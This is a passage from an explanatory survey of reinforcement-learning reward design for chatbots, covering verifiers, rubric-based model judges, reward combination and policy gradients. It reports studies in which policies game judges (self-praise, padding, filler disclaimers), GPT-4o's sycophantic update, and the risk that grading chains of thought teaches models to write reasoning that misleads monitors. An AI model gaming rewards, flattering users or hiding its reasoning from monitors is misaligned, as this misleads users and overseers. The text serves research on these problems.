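c-k(1-c)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c>\frac{k}{1+k}.
$$

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above this confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Giving partial credit for "I don't know" has the same effect as penalising wrong answers. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for right, unsure and wrong replies set the same threshold as 1, 0 and −1, because training compares replies with one another. Under either scheme, answering earns a higher average reward than "I don't know" only when the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Errors in the verifier shift this threshold. If the verifier passes wrong answers at a rate of $a=0.1$ and fails right ones at a rate of $b=0.2$, and each failed reply is penalised by 1, the threshold rises to 57 per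 cent.

A model may not respond as intended to the incentive these thresholds describe. If it never says "I don't know" during training, that answer can't be reinforced. A heavy penalty can also come too early. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a model that gets only 20 per cent of its sums right would earn more by declining them all, and might learn to do so before it learned to add. The only way to find out whether a given penalty makes a chatbot decline the right questions is to train with different penalties and compare the results.

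*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that finished chatbots gave 75.3 per cent of their wrong answers without a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 per cent, so hedges were somewhat informative, but the lack of one was little reassurance. These results are consistent with the argument about guessing but do not prove it, because the study did not vary the rewards used in training. Human preferences may also be a cause, since *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people comparing replies often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

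## Model judges and rubrics

A model judge is a language model that reads the prompt, the reply and written marking instructions, then gives a verdict that the training system turns into a reward. It can try to grade replies that a rule-based verifier can't, such as advice about quitting a job. The developer can change what the judge rewards by rewriting the instructions, without collecting new comparisons from people, but the judge's biases and mistakes become part of the reward.

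### Scores, comparisons and checklists

The simplest instruction is to give one overall score, say from 1 to 5. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes a software framework for model judges, warns that judges asked for a score can settle on one value, such as 3, and give tied whole-number scores even when asked for decimals.

Comparing two replies avoids most ties. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, have a judge compare every pair of rollouts in a group, and reward each rollout with its share of wins:

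$$
R(y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,].
$$

Suppose the group is C, C, B and A from the job example, and the judge prefers candid to balanced and balanced to flattering. A gets 1 and B gets 0.67. If the judge must always name a winner, one of the two identical flattering replies gets 0.33 and the other gets 0, and the difference between them is noise. The average is always one half, so these rewards can't all drift up to the maximum as absolute scores can. The drawback is the number of comparisons, which is 28 for a group of eight and 120 for a group of 16. Many judges are also sensitive to the order of the options, so *Autorubric* shuffles answer options by default.

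The third format is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion "atomic" when the judge only has to decide whether it holds, not how well the reply does on it. Judges seem to be more accurate on yes-or-no questions like these. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87 per cent of the time. On graded scales for qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched only 38 to 58 per cent of the time, although it was usually within one step. Factual accuracy was the only yes-or-no criterion tested, so the difference may come from what was being judged rather than from the format. The same judge was generous overall and often missed long-windedness. It recognised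 70 per cent of the replies labelled too short but only 14 per cent of those labelled too long.

### Adding up a rubric

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, has a scoring formula that many rubric experiments borrow:

$$
r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,v_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.
$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion $j$ describes the reply and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Weights are positive for desirable features and negative for undesirable ones. A reply with every desirable feature and no undesirable one scores 1.

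Suppose the rubric for the job question has four weighted criteria: the reply advises testing demand before resigning (+5), asks about savings (+3), gives a clear recommendation (+2), and praises the decision without mentioning any risk (−4). The positive weights add up to 10.

| Reply | Criteria that apply | Without the penalty | With the penalty | With the penalty, but no score below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
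| A, candid | +5, +2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B, balanced | +3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C, flattering | +2, −4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| D, evasive | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Go for it!" is a clear recommendation, so the flattering reply scores higher than the evasive one without the negative criterion, and lower with it. *Autorubric* raises negative totals to zero, which makes the two replies tie, and a penalty then has no effect on a reply with few points to lose. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a safer way to keep scores between 0 and 1. It gives credit for each undesirable feature that the reply avoids, then divides the total by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The four replies then score 0.79, 0.50, 0.14 and 0.29. This only shifts and stretches the scores in the "with the penalty" column, so an update rule that standardises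 rewards within each group would treat the two versions identically.

### Who writes the criteria

According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on HealthBench. Few developers can afford that much expert work for tens of thousands of training prompts, so language models write many of the rubrics. For the experiments described earlier, Zhang and colleagues had a model compare the policy's reply with a stronger chatbot's and write criteria for whatever the policy had left out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues had several leading models propose criteria independently, then merged the proposals into one list.

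A criterion's wording determines how much the judge has to know. Zhang and colleagues contrast two criteria for a question about why water expands when it freezes. The first is that the reply gives hydrogen bonding as the cause, so the judge only has to look for that statement. The second is that the explanation is scientifically accurate, so the judge has to know the science. The first kind makes a weak judge more reliable, but whoever writes the rubric has to get the facts right, because a mistaken criterion would train the policy to repeat the mistake.

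Some criteria belong to one prompt, like the one about savings. Others, such as not inventing facts, can apply to every prompt. Zhang and colleagues computed the weighted share of criteria met in each set and combined the two:

$$
R(x,y)=0.3\,S_{\text{all prompts}}(y)+0.7\,S_{\text{this prompt}}(x,y).
$$

One study compared general criteria, applied to every prompt, with specific criteria written for each prompt. It tested them on a shopping assistant, using Amazon's private benchmark of 200 conversations. Training on verifiable rewards alone gave a helpfulness score of 55.1. General criteria gave 58.7, specific criteria 67.6, and both together 67.8. Adding the general criteria to the specific ones barely changed helpfulness, but it largely stopped the assistant from recommending the same product twice and inventing product numbers, which it had started doing under the specific criteria alone.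 A rubric written for one question tends to omit faults that could occur in any answer, such as flattery.

### How good does the judge have to be?

A training run needs many verdicts. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an inexpensive judge can provide them. Its rubrics average 11 to 18 criteria per task, and one of its HealthBench runs produces about 96,000 rollouts.

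They first had 52 models grade Qwen3-8B's replies to difficult HealthBench prompts, and compared the verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement ranged from 51 to 96 per cent, excluding one model that almost never returned a verdict, and the most expensive model cost about a thousand times as much to grade with as the cheapest. They then used 12 of the models as judges to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, using GRPO with eight replies per prompt. They also trained the largest on legal and financial questions from PRBench, a similar collection for the professions. Some runs did not finish because of unstable services or cost, so not every judge has a result for every model.

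Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, graded the trained policies on held-out questions as reference judges, and the study averages their scores. Selected results on difficult HealthBench questions follow. F1 measures agreement with the reference judges about which criteria a reply meets, and its maximum is 1.

| Training judge | F1 | Score of Qwen3-8B | Score of Qwen3-1.7B |
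|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | not completed |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No reinforcement learning | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Agreement was a useful guide only at the bottom of the range. This is partly because F1 counts every criterion equally, whereas the reward weights the criteria and the update compares replies within a group. If a judge wrongly credits all eight replies in a group with meeting the same criterion, agreement falls but the advantages stay the same.

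Gemma 4 26B, an open-weights model from Google, offered the best value. Across the medical, legal and financial tests with the 8-billion-parameter policy, training with Gemma as the judge produced 95 per cent of the improvement over the untrained model that the best judge in each test achieved. Its estimated grading cost was 98.8 per cent below that of the reference judges. On a HealthBench sample, grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, a difference due mostly to the price per token. The least expensive judge with at least 80 per cent agreement cost even less than Gemma and produced 82 per cent of the best judge's improvement on average, but only 46 per cent on the mixed set of easy and difficult HealthBench questions.

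Two judges seriously harmed some of the policies trained with them. LFM2 24B, which agreed with the reference judges about half the time, still improved the largest policy on difficult questions but ruined the smallest, whose average reply shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Qwen3 8B had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B, yet a policy built from Qwen3 8B collapsed when Qwen3 8B judged it. Self-judging can't fully explain this, because the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter policies also ended below their starting scores under the same judge. Plesner and colleagues could not find the cause.

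The result is narrower than the title suggests. The researchers didn't train any policy with a reference judge, because grading would have cost too much, so the 98.8 per cent saving is relative to an option they didn't try. They singled out Gemma 4 26B after seeing how the policies trained with it scored, and had no rule that would have picked it in advance. They ran no controlled repeats, so small differences between judges may be due to chance. The smallest policy's results also depended much more on the choice of judge. On the mixed HealthBench questions, training with only three of the eleven judges with completed runs raised it above its starting score.

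The reference judges are also language models and may share biases with the training judges. They agreed unanimously on 81.5 per cent of criteria in one sample. Two human reviewers found no errors in 50 of Claude's verdicts, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small. All four authors work for the training-data company Handshake AI, and one also works at ETH Zurich.

Plesner and colleagues report one warning sign of reward hacking, though they did not test for it. In the legal and financial runs, replies grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900 with every judge, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end, between 35 and 96 per cent of replies were cut off. The longer replies may have contained useful detail, or the rubrics may have rewarded length itself.

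### How policies exploit judges

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for exploitation directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check whether the replies met the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

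| | Weak judge, wrong credits | Strong judge, wrong credits |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

By the end of training, the policy under the weak judge was mostly learning to get credit it didn't deserve. In about a third of the weak judge's errors, the reply met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In another third, the judge inferred something the reply never stated. In most of the rest, the reply was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in almost the same proportions, but about one-seventh as often.

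This seems to contradict the finding that a cheap judge is good enough, especially as GPT-4o-mini agreed with its reference panel on 76 to 83 per cent of criteria, much like Gemma 4 26B in the other study. Training length may explain part of the difference. Under the weak judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score rose until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas Plesner and colleagues stopped their HealthBench runs at about step 100. This is a guess, because the two studies also used different models, prompts and rubrics, but a judge that looks adequate after a short run may become inadequate as training continues.

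Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy improves. In training with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training judge's score was still rising.

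A better judge did not fix the problems in the rubrics themselves. After medical training with the strong judge, the three frontier models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for concision, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

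The likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on things a reply should contain, and only 8.6 per cent on correctness or on things to avoid. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways in which an answer can mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Replies grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a criterion for advising the user to see a healthcare provider, which a policy can meet by adding the same disclaimer to every reply. The evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the policy with rebalanced rubrics, but it is consistent with the results for the judge that detected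 brevity far more often than verbosity. The reference judges in the cheap-judge study graded with the same kind of rubric, so they could have missed this decline.

Judges also have irrelevant preferences. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted some to see how a policy finds them. They added 0.5 to the judge's ordinary score whenever a reply contained a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for its own quality, or a particular layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with one planted preference at a time, on either instruction following or health questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy found and exploited the feature, and the ordinary score stalled or fell while the total kept rising.

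In the instruction-following runs, the policy began exploiting the favoured words at about step 116, the layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. It first exploited features that good replies already tended to contain, probably because training was reinforcing them anyway. Self-praise was more common in poor replies, so the policy took longer to learn to exploit it. Once a policy began exploiting a feature, its use normally rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps. Use of the layout rose more slowly, and Qwen3-4B could produce it only 66 per cent of the time even when told to.

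Self-praise was the most harmful planted preference. After instruction-following training, the policy with this preference scored 23.7 on a test of precise instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without it and 31.7 before training. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares replies, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the other trained policy 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also happened to favour self-praise. A developer who relied on that benchmark might have picked the self-praising policy.

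### Making rubrics harder to exploit

One approach, used in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to remove a random part of each rubric at every training step. The same remaining criteria apply to the whole group of replies, so the scores stay comparable. Removing 30 to 50 per cent worked best. The reward on the training domain stayed close to normal, and a stronger judge gave higher scores to replies to other kinds of question. A policy can still exploit a flaw shared by most of the criteria, such as a general preference for long answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective rubrics before training begins.

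Motwani and colleagues changed the rubric on a schedule, starting with one criterion for good fiction and adding another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always got half the total weight, and the older ones shared the rest. The judge was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, Qwen3-4B, and it compared stories in pairs. With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the training reward had climbed steadily, but the quality of the stories levelled off after a few hundred steps. With the changing rubric and pairwise comparisons, the stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. On one fiction benchmark, the policy trained this way beat the original model 73.9 per cent of the time, against 57.5 per cent for the fixed-rubric policy. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. A small model can evidently work as the judge for a policy trained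 from it, at least when it compares stories instead of marking medical checklists.

Yu and colleagues worked on models that answer questions about images. Where a criterion had a definite answer, such as a time or a position in the picture, the language model only extracted the value from the reply, and a program checked it. They also divided criteria into essential and additional ones, and a reply that failed an essential criterion got no credit for the rest. If advising the user to test demand were essential in the job example, B would get no credit for asking about savings. This stops a policy from making up for a serious failure by meeting easy additional criteria, but it also produces more ties at zero. Compared with checking final answers alone, the whole method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The method also used a specially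 trained judge, so these gains don't show how much each measure contributed.

### What the judge sees

A judge can work better with less information. Yu and colleagues hid the correct answer from the model that extracted values, because it might otherwise copy the answer from its instructions and attribute it to the reply. They also hid the image from the judge, because a judge shown a red hat may give credit for mentioning it when the reply never did. In their audits, hiding this material let fewer bad replies pass and did not make the scoring less accurate overall. For judgements that required understanding, they did show the judge a written reference, since it had to decide whether the reply meant the same thing in other words.

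Grading several criteria at once can also distort a judge's verdicts, because a favourable verdict on one may make a favourable verdict on the next more likely. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore put each criterion to the judge separately. This takes more calls, and Plesner and colleagues let their training judges grade up to three criteria in each.

When a model reasons before answering, the judge can read either the final reply alone or the chain of thought as well. Reading the chain of thought could reveal that the model reached a good answer by bad means. But if the reasoning affects the reward, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, and people who monitor it for signs of bad intentions would learn less. OpenAI states in "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. It had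 earlier found that graders accidentally scored chains of thought during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* presents evidence that this did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research reviewed the analysis and mostly agreed with it.

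## Combining several reward signals

Every grader described so far has weaknesses, such as a reward model's bias towards agreement, so developers use several at once. But the update requires a single advantage for each rollout, so developers must choose how to combine the scores into one number. This choice can change what the chatbot learns even if the graders stay the same.

### Weighted sums

The simplest method is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

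$$
r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y).
$$

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write research reports, with reward weights of 0.5 for a rubric, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citations and 0.1 for using the search tools enough. The rubric got the largest weight because it provides most of the information about the content.

The sum can have different terms for different prompts. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained models on equal shares of four tasks. They marked mathematics right or wrong, graded code by the share of tests passed, used a program to check most of the criteria for following instructions, and had a judge model apply a rubric to creative writing. They also rewarded short replies on every task and added a reward model's score for creative writing.

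Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the job example adds a grader that predicts whether the user will approve of the reply. This approval score gets weight $w$ and the quality score gets $1-w$.

| Reply | Quality | Approval | Total, $w=0.20$ | Total, $w=0.42$ | Total, $w=0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, candid | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.68** | 0.548 | 0.50 |
| B, balanced | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | **0.558** | 0.55 |
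| C, flattering | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.536 | **0.60** |
| D, evasive | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.274 | 0.25 |

The candid reply scores highest when $w$ is below 0.40, the balanced one between 0.40 and about 0.44, and the flattering one above that. Raising $w$ from 0.39 to 0.45 therefore changes the highest-scoring reply from "Don't resign tomorrow" to "Go for it!" Neither grader changes, so the quality grader still ranks the flattering reply last, and a developer who tested either grader separately would get the same results as before.

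Each extra 0.1 of weight on approval reduces the candid reply's lead over the flattering one by 0.14. The approval score accounts for 0.08 of this, and the lower weight on the quality score accounts for the other 0.06. Adding a new signal can therefore cause problems partly by reducing the influence of an existing one.

### A test on real users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran a similar experiment at Meta, whose chatbot lets users attach a heart to a message. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and added its score to those of a helpfulness grader, weighted 0.7, and a safety grader, weighted 0.3. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

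| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both models trained on hearts were more cheerful than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

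The heart grader predicted real users' hearts well. Across ten earlier models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts. Hearts are rare, so the 28 per cent rise only took them from about 0.10 to 0.128 per cent of messages. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from under 1 per cent to nearly 19 per cent.

Each grader in this experiment had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness grader didn't score the replies that the heart grader rewarded. That may have made the goodbyes easier to learn. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

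### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had seen that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

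In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it explained more fully that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

OpenAI is less certain about which of these changes caused the problem. Its "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial by itself but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

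Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it now calls the wrong decision. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because thumbs ratings were among its measures of success. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model does well in both training and the trial.

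Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, commented that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. Steven Adler, another former employee, welcomed OpenAI's admission that it had no sycophancy test. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the reward weights or describes a training run with one of the changes removed, so outsiders can't check the explanation. It is also unclear how new the signal was, since the first post describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of training. Meta's results make the explanation plausible, but they came from a different model and a different kind of feedback.

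OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Putting scores on a common scale

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. If the approval grader in the job example scored replies from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 0.1 would have the same effect on the ranking as a weight of 0.53 on the original scale, and the flattering reply would rank first. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured such an imbalance between two rewards. One drove the update about ten times as strongly as the other until the researchers rescaled both.

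The usual remedy is to standardise each score within its group, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$
z_{ik}=\frac{r_{ik}-\bar r_k}{s_k}.
$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is rollout $i$'s score from grader $k$, and $\bar r_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that grader's scores in the group. The training system then applies the weights to these standardised scores.

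This also changes the effect of the weights. In a group with one of each reply to the job question, the approval scores are more spread out than the quality scores, so dividing each by its standard deviation makes approval count for less relative to quality. The balanced reply now starts to score highest at $w=0.51$ instead of 0.40, and the flattering one at 0.56 instead of 0.44. In a group of C, C, B and A, the two thresholds are 0.47 and 0.51, so the same weight can favour different replies in different groups.

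Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue for standardising each reward separately, because GRPO standardises only the total and so loses information. With two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the rollouts in the second case differ on both rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, the model trained with their method reached 32.8 per cent accuracy and used the right format 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO.

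Standardising can also magnify trivial differences. Scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 become identical to scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, and in a trial run this made training faster. When Liu and colleagues left out the division in GRPO, their model never learned the required format. The results may differ because Weng and colleagues had already scaled all their scores from 0 to 1, whereas Liu and colleagues used tool-calling rewards that ranged from −3 to 3 for correctness and from 0 to 1 for format.

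### Gates

A gate makes one reward depend on another. Suppose approval counts in the job example only if a reply scores at least 0.5 for quality. With $w=0.50$, the candid reply earns 0.50, the balanced one 0.55, the flattering one 0.10 and the evasive one 0.20. No weight can now give the flattering reply the highest reward, although approval still affects whether the candid or the balanced reply gets it. But this protection depends on the quality grader. If the grader mistakenly gave the flattering reply 0.5, it would pass the gate and earn 0.75, more than any other reply.

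Some gates cancel the whole reward. *FACES* (2026), which describes a chatbot for emotional support, gives zero to any reply in the wrong format. For other replies, the total can't exceed the lowest of the scores for understanding the user, choosing a strategy and writing the response, so a good score for understanding can't make up for a poor response as it could in a plain sum.

Giving one reward only when another has been earned can work where changing its weight does not. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The model learned to write less, which is easier than solving harder problems, but lost some accuracy. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often replies exceeded the limit. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. Before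 training, the model scored 55.4 per cent on the AIME competition problems and exceeded the limit 85.6 per cent of the time. Under their method, the new condition raised accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent and the share of replies over the limit from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) also favours gates, based on experiments with a search agent. With a plain weighted sum, the agent collected the secondary rewards while its accuracy fell. Standardising every reward separately did poorly too, because being correct then counted no more than avoiding redundancy. Giving the secondary rewards only for correct answers was the one method that worked.

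Even a gate can fail once the scores are standardised. Leng and colleagues give the example of eight correct answers, one of which has a length score 0.01 below the others. Because all eight tie on correctness, only length affects the advantages, and standardising magnifies the tiny difference so much that the slightly longer answer gets a combined score of −2.47. It is penalised more than a wrong answer in a group with four wrong answers and four correct ones of acceptable length, where each wrong answer gets −1.87.

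Their solution adjusts the secondary scores within each group so that a reply with a higher main score never gets a lower secondary score, and replies with a perfect main score all get the same secondary score. They compared this with keeping the secondary rewards unchanged and with dropping them, using the separate standardisation from *GDPO* throughout. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, dropping the secondary rewards raised the average mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. Adjusting them raised mathematics by 7.4 and writing by 6.3. Halving the secondary rewards' weights improved mathematics much less than dropping the rewards did.

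The writing result is less reliable than the mathematics result, because the same judge supplied the training reward and scored the writing tests. With a different judge, the gains in writing were smaller, and on an OLMo model five of the seven competing methods did better. All the runs also used the same mixture of tasks, and almost all the secondary rewards concerned length.

### What each signal contributes

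Weng and colleagues tested the parts of a mixed reward by removing them. Their full reward combines a rubric score, an overall score from a model judge and the share of programmed checks that a reply passes:

$$
R=\frac{s_{\text{rubric}}+s_{\text{checks}}+\alpha\,s_{\text{overall}}}{2+\alpha}.
$$

For prompts with nothing to check, they left out $s_{\text{checks}}$ and divided by $1+\alpha$. They lowered $\alpha$ steadily during training because they expected the overall score to help most at the start, but they did not compare this with other schedules.

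Each run trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a different reward, keeping the prompts, settings and amount of training fixed. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, and WritingBench uses a separate judge, GPT-4.1, to grade writing.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Existing reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
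| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The existing reward model improved writing about as much as the rubric did, but made the chatbot slightly worse at following instructions. Adding the overall score to the rubric helped only a little in training, although it had helped a great deal in ranking finished replies. On RewardBench 2, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall score alone 80.0 and the two together 84.7.

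The checks did the reverse, raising the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.4 points, to 85.1, but giving the largest gain on IFEval of any addition to the rubric. To find out why, Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with checkable constraints, each with 16 replies, and scored every reply ten times. The top-scoring reply met every constraint 48.0 per cent of the time without the checks and 69.5 per cent with them. The checks also made the scores more consistent. Rescoring changed the sign of a reply's advantage in 18.6 per cent of cases without them and 11.8 per cent with them.

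## The policy-gradient update: PPO, GRPO and their successors

After combining the graders' scores into one reward per rollout, the training system uses that reward to update the model's billions of weights. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight, using only the reward and the model's own probabilities. Current algorithms add ways to reduce noise and reuse rollouts, and some of these additions affect the length and variety of a chatbot's replies.

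### From a reward to a change in the weights

For a single prompt, the average reward is

$$
J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).
$$

Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta J$, lists how fast $J$ would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities contribute:

$$
\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x).
$$

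Nobody can add this up over every possible reply. But the derivative of $\log\pi$ is $\nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over replies that the policy itself writes:

$$
\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].
$$

The training system can estimate that average by sampling. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the system samples a reply, scores it, and raises the log-probability of each of its tokens in proportion to the reward. This algorithm is called REINFORCE, and Ronald Williams published it in 1992.

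All four replies in the job example have positive scores, so this rule would push up whichever reply the model happened to sample, including the flattering one. Over many samples the errors average out, because better replies get bigger pushes and probabilities must sum to one. To reduce the noise in each update, the system subtracts a baseline $b$, a number that does not depend on the sampled reply. This leaves the average unchanged, because

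$$
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.
$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the same proof token by token. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage.

Suppose the model stores one adjustable number for each of the four replies and converts them into probabilities with the sampling formula at a temperature of 1. Here is how each possible sample would change the flattering reply's number, with and without a baseline of 0.40, which is the policy's average score.

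| Sampled reply | Probability | Push on C, no baseline | Push on C, baseline 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, candid | 10% | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| B, balanced | 30% | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| C, flattering | 50% | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| D, evasive | 10% | −0.20 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The baseline leaves the average unchanged but reduces the variance from 0.042 to 0.002. Without it, the system would need about 21 times as many samples for an equally accurate estimate, and half of those samples would move the flattering reply's probability in the wrong direction.

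The average push is +0.04 for the candid reply, +0.06 for the balanced one, −0.10 for the flattering one and 0 for the evasive one. The balanced reply gets a bigger push than the candid one despite its lower score, because the model writes it three times as often. One step of size 1 would change the probabilities, in the same order, from 10, 30, 50 and 10 per cent to 10.7, 32.7, 46.4 and 10.3 per cent. The evasive reply gains a little despite its push of 0, because the probability that the flattering reply loses is spread across the other three.

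Real updates are far noisier than this example. Lambert says in *Lecture 4* that gradients are orders of magnitude noisier in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, and recommends large batches as one of the easiest ways to stabilise a run.

### PPO

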